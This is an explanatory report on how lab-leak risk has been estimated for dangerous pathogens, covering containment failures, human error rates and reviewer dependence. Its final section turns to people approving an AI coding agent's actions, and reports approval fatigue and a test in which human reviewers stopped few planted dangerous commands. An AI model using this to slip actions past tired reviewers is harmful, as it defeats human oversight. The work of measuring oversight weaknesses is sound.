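Klotz assumed thirty laboratories working for ten years. At the recorded rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one escape is 45%. With only Fouchier's tenfold credit for better practices, it falls to 5.8%, and with his full figure of one in a million, it falls to 0.03%. Because 5.8% is still substantial, the case for negligible risk also depends on his later credits.

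Fouchier (2015) made some fair points in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, not thirty, and that all of them had rigorous precautions. He complained that Klotz had offered no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to allow for those precautions. But he accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's criticisms: that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus.

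He had also pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because at the ordinary BSL-3 rate of 0.2%, seven laboratories working for ten years would average only about 0.14 infections in total, even if the extra precautions did nothing.

In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz later judged the factor of ten reasonable for mechanical failures but probably too generous once human error was included.

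### The Kansas laboratory: from 70% to 0.11%

The second dispute concerned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, which the US Department of Homeland Security planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York. Its scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle and pigs, and other threats to livestock. Congress withheld the construction money until the National Research Council, an independent scientific advisory body, had reviewed the department's risk assessment.

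The National Research Council read the first assessment, from 2010, as implying a 70% chance that the virus would escape and start an outbreak within 50 years. That figure came from only two routes of escape, on objects and in the airways of workers without respirators. It may have been too low, because the Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found that the department had left out important operating risks, such as the daily cleaning of rooms that held large animals.

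Congress ordered a revision. The department's new assessment, in February 2012, covered 142 events that could lead to a release and put the total chance of one at about 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The earlier estimate of 70% over 50 years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 2.4% a year, so the estimated yearly risk fell by a factor of about 1,100, even though the new assessment included many more events.

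The department's estimate of the risk from everyday work fell much more. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the department now thought earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times as likely to cause a release as ordinary operations, which leaves operations with roughly one chance in a million per year. In 2010, two operational routes had accounted for the entire 2.4%. Although nobody had operated the laboratory, the department had therefore cut its estimate of the operational risk more than twenty-thousandfold in two years.

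The department drew an event tree, a branching diagram also used for chemical plants, for each way the virus could leave each area, such as through air, liquid waste or a worker's body. It assigned the safeguard at each branch a probability of failure and two figures for how much it would reduce the escaping virus, one if it worked and one if it failed. The Council considered the method sound and a clear improvement on 2010, but disputed many of the numbers.

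#### What changed in the design

Some of the reduction may have been genuine, and the Council accepted that better building plans might explain it. By 2012 the plans were 65% complete, and the Council thought they looked competent and met international standards.

But the department's calculation did not clearly reflect the improved design. For instance, the plans included a section hardened against winds of up to 228 miles per hour, but the tornado estimate assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus. The Council concluded that the department's risk estimates for tornadoes and earthquakes were too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude for earthquakes. The department gave too little credit to the structure, whose strength engineers can calculate, and a lot of credit to how it expected people to behave.

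#### What changed in the assumptions

The respirators are the clearest example. In 2010, workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the 70% figure. The new assessment stated that staff would always wear them around infected animals, and the Council suspected that the department had added this rule because of the earlier result. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere did not require respirators. The department assumed that respirators would fail only 2.5% of the time, which amounts to a credit of 40.

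The evidence for that figure was poor. National Research Council reviewers checked a study the department had cited, on workers after Hurricane Katrina, and found a failure rate of about 75%. For badly fitting masks, the department had taken a published failure rate of about 25% and divided it by ten, on the grounds that the laboratory would require a proper fit. A failure rate of 25% would give a credit of 4, and a rate of 75% would give about 1.3. Other data came from controlled tests, which measured how well the masks filtered but not how well they would fit someone restraining a cow.

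The Council also doubted whether respirators mattered much. In experiments with a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from carrying the infection between animal rooms. If that holds more widely, the 2010 assessment overstated the risk from this route, and part of the later reduction was justified for a reason the department did not give.

Several other assumptions lowered the estimate:

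- For spills and similar accidents, the department assumed a virus concentration at least 100 times lower than the Council considered typical of common laboratory work.
- On at least one route, it assumed that staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities, with little justification.
- It treated all failures as independent of one another.
- It treated equipment as either working fully or not working at all, and so left out a filter or steriliser that had lost some of its effectiveness without triggering an alarm.

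The department also took credit for safeguards that did not exist. Its estimates of how far an outbreak would spread relied largely on better surveillance and emergency plans that it expected to have by the planned opening in 2020. The Council found no sign that the necessary capabilities were on their way.

Like Fouchier, the department described its values as conservative. The Council warned that several modest errors could multiply into a very large one. Three tenfold errors would produce nearly all of the fall between 2010 and 2012.

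National Research Council reviewers concluded that the revised assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk. They did not offer an alternative figure, and they stressed that the flaws in the assessment did not imply that the building was flawed. But they observed that the very small risks it estimated did not fit experience with most complex modern industrial systems. There were also so few comparable laboratories that little operating history was available to check the estimates.

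### Gryphon Scientific and the missing data

Fouchier had expected an official study to replace his assumptions with exact numbers. The US government commissioned it from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, as part of the review that accompanied the funding pause. The risk and benefit analysis, completed in 2016, was the most detailed of its kind. The firm traced accidents step by step from the laboratory bench to the wider population, for altered strains of influenza and of the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

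Like everyone else, Gryphon's analysts found that laboratories had hardly any data on how often their staff made particular mistakes. They borrowed error rates that researchers had measured in other industries, which was better than inventing a factor of ten. But somebody still had to judge that a laboratory worker handling a tube resembles a worker doing a comparable task in a factory or a power plant.

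Gryphon also focused on relative risk, comparing an altered strain with its natural counterpart in the same laboratory. This avoids much of the argument over how much credit containment deserves, because if containment fails equally often for both strains, its failure rate cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. The comparison can show that an alteration makes a virus, say, five times as dangerous to work with, but not whether the work was acceptably safe to begin with, since that depends on the failure rate.

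The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used Gryphon's inputs to work out an absolute figure. Counting only escapes through an infected worker, it put the chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories working for ten years at 1.8 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. This is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 6,000 times higher than the upper end of Fouchier's.

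## How often did biocontainment fail in practice?

Containment can fail without making anyone ill. A microbe may escape from a safety cabinet and reach nobody, reach a worker who takes antibiotics in time, or infect a worker who goes home and passes it on. Published failure rates vary widely, largely because researchers count failures at different stages, from escape to onward infection.

### Reports from American laboratories

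The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous microbes and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. These laboratories must report every theft, loss and release. A release means the material got past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet, or that a worker may have come into contact with it.

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth case the laboratory found the missing material. Unregistered laboratories, which mostly come across these microbes while testing samples, sent in 190 of the release reports. The 230 registered institutions sent in the other 83, an average of 0.36 each. Employers gave 945 people medical checks or treatment afterwards, and nobody fell ill.

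The rate of incident reports from registered institutions has hardly changed. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, counted 749 between 2009 and 2015, or about 0.37 per institution per year.

Infections are much rarer than reported releases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, none of them fatal or passed to anyone else, according to *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives 639 release reports for the same years, so about one reported release in 58 led to an infection.

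Changes in what laboratories count can look like changes in safety. Yearly reports to the CDC rose from 16 to 269 over those seven years, and the officials thought this was mainly because laboratories had learned about the rules. At the US Army's infectious disease institute, incidents per entry to the BSL-4 laboratories rose almost fivefold between 2010 and 2011, from 0.054% to 0.261%. The institute had started recording pinholes and small tears in outer gloves.

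### Worldwide counts

*Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023) points out that most countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. Researchers who want a worldwide count therefore have to assemble one from journals, official documents and news stories.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving microbes that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Most were accidents, but some were deliberate attacks. The search was not systematic, and Manheim and Lewis called the count a lower bound. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71.

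The list includes a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009. The Federal Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died since 2003, but presumably it counts only regulated work. The list also includes the flu strain that reappeared in 1977 and infected millions of people, though a simple count would give it the same weight as one infected worker. People almost certainly reintroduced the strain, but it is unclear whether they did so through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

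Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched the scientific literature and official reports for 2000 to 2021. According to Ross and Harper's summary, they found 94 incident reports covering 309 infected people, and 16 escapes from containment. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) reports that eight of the infections were fatal. A later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), also including Blacksell, covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections. Much of the increase is likely to come from differences between the searches, because three more years probably don't explain why the total more than doubled.

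In the longest survey, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 were fatal and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. They then looked for features that distinguished these 148 from the rest.

CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* (2026) gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Failure to inactivate a microbe (kill it or make it harmless before further work) had an odds ratio for outbreaks of 99.8, compared with 5.9 for leaks of wastewater or infectious aerosols and 4.4 for poor decontamination or waste handling. If, for example, 2% of incidents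 in the comparison group led to outbreaks, an odds ratio of 99.8 would mean a probability of about 67%, and a ratio of 5.9 would mean about 11%.

Higher biosafety levels were associated with fewer outbreaks in part of the analysis, but the team considered the level much less important than the cause of the accident.

These figures cover only incidents that somebody wrote up, and incidents are far more likely to be written up if they cause an outbreak. About 13% of the incidents in this survey led to outbreaks, while none of the 273 releases reported to the American programme in 2024 made anybody ill. The ratio for failed inactivation may also be inflated, because a failure that infects nobody can easily go unnoticed.

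### Klotz's two answers

Lynn Klotz, the critic of Fouchier's flu estimate, later tried to calculate a release probability from the American records. He searched publications from 2012 to 2018 and found at least fourteen institutions working on especially dangerous flu strains, most of them altered to spread between mammals. He calculated the chance that at least one of the fourteen would have a "community release" within five years. He defined this as a worker catching an infection and leaving the building with it because it went undetected or unreported, whether or not anyone else caught it.

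He used two sets of records. The select-agent reports for 2003 to 2017 contained ten infections that fitted his definition and four that might. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) collects reports of incidents with genetically modified microbes, and its files for 2004 to 2017 contained 13 such infections.

| Records and assumption | Infections | Institution-years | Rate per institution-year | Chance of a release from 14 institutions in five years |
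|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent reports, clear cases only | 10 | 4,067 | 0.25% | 16% |
| Select-agent reports, including doubtful cases | 14 | 4,067 | 0.34% | 21% |
| NIH reports, all 58 reporting institutions active since 2004 | 13 | 812 | 1.6% | 68% |
| NIH reports, each institution counted from its first report | 13 | 458 | 2.8% | 87% |

The two sets contain similar numbers of infections, so the gap comes almost entirely from the difference in institution-years. The select-agent programme has a count of its registered institutions, but reporting to NIH was sporadic, so Klotz had to work from the 58 institutions that had sent in at least one report. Both of his NIH calculations therefore leave out every institution that never reported, including any that worked for fourteen years without an accident.

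That omission could explain the whole difference. If the NIH rules had covered 285 institutions, about as many as the select-agent programme, 13 infections in fourteen years would give a yearly rate of 0.33% and a five-year chance of 20%. Unreported infections would push the figure back up.

Klotz called the difference a mystery and offered other possible reasons. Workers may take less care with milder microbes, and the FBI helps enforce the select-agent rules. Four of the 13 NIH infections were latent infections with tuberculosis, which spreads easily through the air. Excluding them lowers the 68% figure to 54%, but there is a case for keeping them because flu also spreads through the air.

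The select-agent range of 16% to 21% is the better supported of the two because its denominator is known. It is still an indirect estimate for flu, since all the infections it is based on were bacterial, though Klotz argued that human error depends little on which microbe a person is handling. If flu laboratories were ten times safer than average, as Fouchier assumed, the 16% would fall to 1.7%.

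### Four failures

#### SARS, 2003 and 2004

The SARS virus infected six laboratory workers in three Asian cities after the 2003 epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes each case. In Singapore, a student in a BSL-3 laboratory was working with West Nile virus samples that also contained SARS virus. In Taipei, a scientist in a BSL-4 laboratory found a leaking waste bag, disinfected the spill inadequately because he was in a hurry, and then flew to a conference.

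In Beijing, staff at the national virology institute relied on a chemical treatment to inactivate the SARS virus before they took it out of high containment. Nobody had verified that the treatment worked. Four people at the institute caught SARS, including a student who did not work with the virus. She took a train home while ill, and her infection led to seven more, one of them fatal. Two of the four had fallen ill in February 2004, but officials did not confirm until May that they had had SARS.

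#### Pirbright, 2007

Pirbright, in southern England, was the only British site allowed to store foot-and-mouth virus. A vaccine factory there partly disinfected its waste and sent it through a pipe to a neighbouring institute for final treatment. According to Manheim and Lewis, staff knew that the first treatment was not enough, so safety depended on the pipe and the final treatment.

A damaged drain at the site very likely leaked. Vehicles carried contaminated mud to farms, 278 animals caught the disease, and the outbreak cost about £200 million. People at the site had known about the damage but had not repaired it.

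#### Dugway, found in 2015

The laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, killed anthrax bacteria so that other laboratories could study them without high containment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that over twelve years Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories, believing it was dead (GAO report, quoted in Klotz 2019).

The GAO also found 11 cases of failed inactivation beyond the 10 that the select-agent programme had already identified. Officials had therefore missed at least half of the known cases of this failure, which is the kind that the century-long survey links most strongly to outbreaks. In some cases, live Ebola or Marburg virus had moved from BSL-4 to laboratories with less protection.

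#### Lanzhou, 2019

A factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou made animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people can catch by inhaling the microbe. The factory disinfected the waste gas from its fermentation tanks, but for several weeks in July and August 2019 it used expired disinfectant. The wind carried live bacteria to a veterinary institute and nearby homes.

Doctors found the first infections in November. A year later, 68,571 people had been tested and 10,528 of them were positive, though nobody had died. The case is better evidence about disinfection than about biosafety levels, because the factory was not a high-containment laboratory.

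In Beijing, Dugway and Lanzhou, staff relied on a treatment to kill the microbe. When the treatment failed, the later safeguards failed too, because people don't use a sealed cabinet or a protective suit for material they think is dead. This common-cause failure could continue for years because there was no visible sign of it.

### Accidents that never reach the record

Manheim (2021), in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, asked biosafety officers how laboratories handle accident reports. Sixty answered, and 82% of them agreed that disincentives keep workers from reporting incidents. Of those officers, 59% mentioned loss of funding and 51% mentioned fear of losing a job. About half mentioned social pressure, and about half mentioned the difficulty of making a report. 82% of the officers also said that workers knew reporting was important for their own safety,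 so workers may keep quiet even if they understand the danger.

When workers do report an accident, outsiders may never hear of it. Nearly all the officers said their laboratories required reports of some exposures, but 63% said the reports did not usually leave the institution.

The survey measured opinions about incentives, so it can't be used to estimate how many accidents went unreported. Manheim estimated the response rate at under 9% and suspected that the most careless laboratories were the least likely to answer. One officer guessed that colleagues reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with select agents. If that guess is roughly right, counts of select-agent incidents need little correction, but broader counts need a lot.

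Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous survey in Belgium that comes closer to a measurement. Only three laboratory infections had become public there, but staff disclosed another 74 to 95 for 2007 to 2012. On those figures, the public record contained 3% to 4% of the infections. The survey covered hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories, so the same percentage may not apply to high containment. However, at least 19 of the infections that had not been made public involved microbes in the second-highest risk class.

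Even the select-agent reports may have gaps. The inspector general of the US health department found that 201 of 275 registered institutions reported no incidents between 2013 and 2015. If every institution had experienced incidents at the average rate of 0.37 a year, only about a third would have had none in that period. The CDC worried that some of the institutions that reported no incidents were failing to report them.

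For *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), the HHS inspector general questioned 21 institutions and found no evidence of underreporting at any of them. Those that had never reported an incident had three laboratories on average, compared with nine at the others, so their smaller size partly explains the lack of reports. But the investigators relied on the institutions' own answers and on earlier inspections, which would not necessarily reveal an unreported accident. Ten of the 21 institutions cited obstacles to reporting, most often fear of the consequences.

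### Missing denominators

A base rate also requires a measure of how much work the laboratories did, and nobody has one outside a few regulated programmes. Merler and colleagues put the number of BSL-4 laboratories worldwide at 38 in about 2010, but the worldwide number of BSL-3 laboratories was unknown. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, and in 2009 GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories. The 309 infections in Blacksell's review therefore can't be turned into a rate, even if that count is complete.

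Institution-years are also an uneven measure. One of the institutions that the inspector general questioned only stored select agents, while others ran several busy laboratories, yet a year at any of them counts the same. Laboratory entries, which the US Army's institute uses, or hours worked would be better measures.

Canada has required laboratories to report incidents since its current rules came into force. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reported events between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures, and calculated incident rates. A later report, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, records three confirmed infections that year and no exposures to microbes in the highest risk group.

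### The case that containment mostly works

In the laboratories' defense, most incidents infect nobody. Manheim and Lewis estimate that about 1% of possible releases in recent select-agent data led to an infection. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP in 2013 that biomedical science had "a very good track record as an industry".

The step from release to infection reduces the harm by a factor of roughly 60 to 100. Protective equipment and prompt treatment deserve some of the credit, but many releases involve too little material to infect anyone or do not reach anyone. The factor also comes mainly from accidents that people noticed. In eight of the 11 incidents behind Klotz's NIH figure, neither the workers nor their institution knew how the infection had happened, so prompt treatment could not have helped. The 11 incidents are not typical, because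 Klotz selected them for infections that had gone undetected or unreported.

The CDC officials also compared the infection rate in registered laboratories, 1.6 per 10,000 authorised workers a year, with the illness rate in scientific research as a whole, about 16 to 22 per 10,000. The comparison somewhat favours the laboratories, because the first rate includes only infections with listed microbes, while the second includes all occupational illnesses.

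There is good evidence that biocontainment improved over the long term. Medical records from the American biological weapons programme show 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year, according to Manheim and Lewis. That period began before modern safety equipment was routine and many of the vaccines existed. The select-agent laboratories, with about 10,000 authorised workers, had fewer than two infections a year between 2004 and 2010. Weapons work may have been more dangerous, but better practice probably explains some of the tenfold fall.

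The worldwide counts are much weaker evidence. Surveys up to 1976 found nearly 4,000 infections, compared with 309 in the review covering 2000 to 2021. Ross and Harper explain that the figures are not comparable because the earlier researchers also asked laboratory staff about unpublished accidents.

Recent progress is also hard to detect. Registered American institutions reported releases at almost the same rate in 2024 as between 2009 and 2015. Manheim and Lewis suggest that better reporting can hide a fall in actual accidents, and note that a growing share of recorded infections caused no symptoms and were detected only through blood tests.

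### The gap between claim and record

The clearest comparison is with the Kansas livestock laboratory, where the US Department of Homeland Security put the chance of releasing foot-and-mouth virus at 1 in 46,000 per year. The same virus had escaped from Pirbright in 2007. If fifty sites worldwide handled the live virus throughout the 42 years that Manheim and Lewis cover, one escape would mean a rate of 1 in 2,100 site-years, about 22 times the department's estimate for Kansas. About 1,100 sites would have had to operate throughout that period for the department's rate to predict one escape.

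The gap is larger for everyday operations alone, which is where Pirbright failed. The department put that risk at about one in a million per year, and one escape in 2,100 site-years is nearly 500 times that rate. The Manheim and Lewis list also includes several accidents between 1978 and 2004 in which cattle caught the disease at Plum Island, which the Kansas laboratory was to replace. Counting any of these as escapes would widen the gap further.

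One escape is weak evidence, however. Even at the department's rate, fifty sites would have had about a 1 in 22 chance of at least one escape in that time. Pirbright also had old drains and a factory that grew the virus in 10,000-litre quantities, so a new research building might well contain it better. The gap of 20 to 500 is therefore a rough estimate that also depends on a guess about the number of sites.

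Fouchier's claim of less than one infection in a million years is harder to check. The select-agent records show 2,500 to 3,400 undetected or unreported infections per million institution-years, but the difference comes from the reductions in risk he credited to a small staff, better equipment, vaccines and drugs. Testing those reductions would require infection records from many laboratories with the same precautions. Only a handful of such laboratories exist, so even if none had recorded an infection, that would be weak evidence for his claim.

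The American programme states that regulated work has caused no reported illness among the public, which is consistent with the record so far. But by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to Fouchier's data, no cases in 4,067 institution-years gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,400 per institution per year, so the record can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. Most of the infections were also with bacteria that rarely spread between people. SARS does spread between people, and one of the six laboratory workers who caught it passed it on.

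The record of past failures is least useful for estimating the risk of the largest harm, a pandemic. Published estimates of the chance that a laboratory starts a flu pandemic range from about 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year to 1 in 33 billion. The 1977 flu may have come from a laboratory, but researchers don't know how it would have escaped or how many laboratories were working with such strains at the time. The origin of COVID-19 also remains undetermined. According to Dhawan and colleagues, a World Health Organization advisory group found that spread from animals was the best-supported explanation, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it requested.

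## How much does human error reduce the protection a safeguard gives?

Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, attributed to human error 594 (79%) of the 749 containment failures that American select-agent laboratories reported between 2009 and 2015. These 594 incidents were needle sticks and similar injuries, spills and dropped containers, animal bites, work outside a safety cabinet, and departures from procedure. The rest were equipment failures and problems with protective clothing, although people probably caused some of those too.

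Human error caused a lower share of the incidents in the NIH reports on genetically modified microbes, 86 of 128, or 67%. About two-thirds of these errors were slips of the hand, most of which punctured skin or spilled liquid. A quarter were failures to follow a rule, and only 3% came from a lack of knowledge.

Going by the select-agent figures, perfect equipment would have prevented only about a fifth of the incidents. But the share of incidents attributed to human error doesn't show how often people make mistakes, because nobody counted the tasks they completed safely. That share also depends on how far back an analyst traces the cause. Klotz counted the Pirbright leak as an infrastructure failure, although people had left a known fault unrepaired.

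### Why an alarm needs a person

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports a result from Gryphon Scientific's risk analysis of altered viruses. If a laboratory's exhaust fan failed, the chance that somebody would respond wrongly to the airflow alarm was about 32 times (1.5 orders of magnitude) as high as the chance of the fan failing in the first place.

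The credit given to an alarm assumes that people respond to it correctly. Suppose an alarm fails to sound 1 time in 1,000, and staff respond wrongly 1 time in 30 when it does sound. Together they fail about 1 time in 29, so they earn a credit of 29, far below the 1,000 that would be given for the alarm alone. An alarm ten times as reliable would raise the credit only to about 30.

Gryphon borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. Its analysts found measurements from biological workplaces in only one study, which covered bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. Earlier assessments had either left human error out of their calculations or, like the 2012 assessment of the Kansas laboratory, used one failure rate for every kind of error.

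People can also make an accident worse after it happens. Klotz describes a scientist in Novosibirsk who caught Marburg virus in 1990 from blood serum that he assumed was no longer infectious. When he felt unwell, he went home without telling the laboratory's medical service, and the next day he entertained ten guests. None of them caught the disease, but one man's mistakes had caused both the containment and the medical follow-up to fail.

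### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysis covers methods for estimating how often people will make particular mistakes. One of the most widely used comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), by Swain and Guttmann. An analyst breaks a job into steps and draws an event tree, like the one for the Kansas laboratory. The analyst gives each step a basic error probability and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or confusing labels.

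As with equipment, multiplying these probabilities understates the risk if one failure makes the next more likely. In their draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the example of a technician who calibrates three instruments in turn. If each calibration independently went wrong 1 time in 100, all three would be wrong once in a million jobs.

But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three instruments, and sets it up wrongly 1 time in 100. When the setup is wrong, the first calibration is certain to be wrong too. Swain and Guttmann judged that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting, and that the tenth would miscalibrate the third as well. All three instruments are therefore wrong once in 1,000 jobs, a thousand times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

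### What a second reviewer adds

The same problem arises when one person checks another's work. A case that misled the first reviewer may mislead the second for the same reason, and a second reviewer who trusts the first may look less carefully. The 1983 method accounts for this with five levels of dependence. The formulas in the table give the chance that the second reviewer misses a problem the first has missed, where *k* is the chance that the second would miss it when working independently. The figures assume that each reviewer alone misses 1 problem in 100.

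| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses, out of cases the first missed | Both miss, per 10,000 cases | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k* | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 6% | 6 | 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 15% | 15 | 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 51% | 51 | 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

With moderate dependence, the second reviewer misses (1 + 6 × 0.01)/7, or about 15%, of the cases that got past the first. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, the first reviewer misses 100 and the second misses about 15 of those. If their errors were independent, we would expect only one case to get past both. Even a second reviewer who never made an independent mistake would miss one in seven of the cases the first reviewer missed, so moderate dependence limits the second reviewer's credit to a sevenfold reduction in missed cases.

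Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advised them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, or when the people doing them have similar training and status, and to choose the higher level if in doubt.

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is also optimistic for routine checking. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker misses about 10% of errors with a checklist or written procedure and about 20% without one. They used 1% only for checkers who do something active, such as taking their own measurements. They assumed that a second routine checker misses 50% of errors, and they gave no credit for further checkers. Two routine checkers with written procedures would therefore together miss 5% of errors and get a credit of 20.

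These estimates drew partly on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare and the work was passive. Someone reading an AI agent's mostly harmless actions usually works under the same conditions. In one experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third found about 15% more each. After the sixth, further inspections found essentially nothing.

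Swain and Guttmann also saw an inspection that provided no real check. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and watch the meter while an assembler tightened it. Instead, he asked the assembler what the correct tightness was. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who made the usual assumption that inspection cuts the chance of failure tenfold would have underestimated that chance by a factor of ten.

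The dependence formulas have weak support. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the levels had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for four decades even though the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. On the handbook's scale, moderate dependence corresponds to 14% and high dependence to 50%.

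That suggests the standard levels may be too low, but the evidence is thin. Each pair of actions had at most 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Yang and Park assumed a basic error rate of 1 in 1,000, but the students failed the first action between 6% and 33% of the time, depending on the pair. Assuming a basic error rate of 13% instead would reduce the lowest estimate from 20% to 8%. The experiment also tested successive actions by one person, which may depend on each other more than the judgements of two reviewers do.

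### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also take credit for how people will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how that rating depended on the pilots.

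Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions. A hazard's rating determines the safety requirements for the equipment, so giving credit for the pilots' response reduced the protection that engineers had to build in.

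Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, which moved the tail surface as MCAS would. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In real flights, a faulty sensor also triggered the control column's stall-warning shake and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

After such a fault, a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches that disconnect the automatic system and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The system seems to have been reconnected shortly before the crash.

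On the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. Their captain disconnected the system, turned it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. It stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so its finding concerns the assumptions, not the pilots' competence.

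The faulty sensor forced the pilots to respond and also set off several alarms at once, which probably made a correct response less likely. Boeing's simulator tests required pilots to respond but left out the alarms, so they could not show how reliable pilots would be in a real sensor failure. A test of human reviewers would have the same weakness if it showed them a few suspicious actions in isolation, when their real job was to find such actions among hundreds of ordinary ones.

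### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

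Reviewers with a high approval rate may still be careful, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

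Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a prepared environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. It also gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it labels dangerous.

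| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Probability of failure on demand | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Automated review | 89% | 0.11 | 9 |

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue is only part of the explanation. Some testers may have trusted the agent too much (automation bias) or not understood the command.

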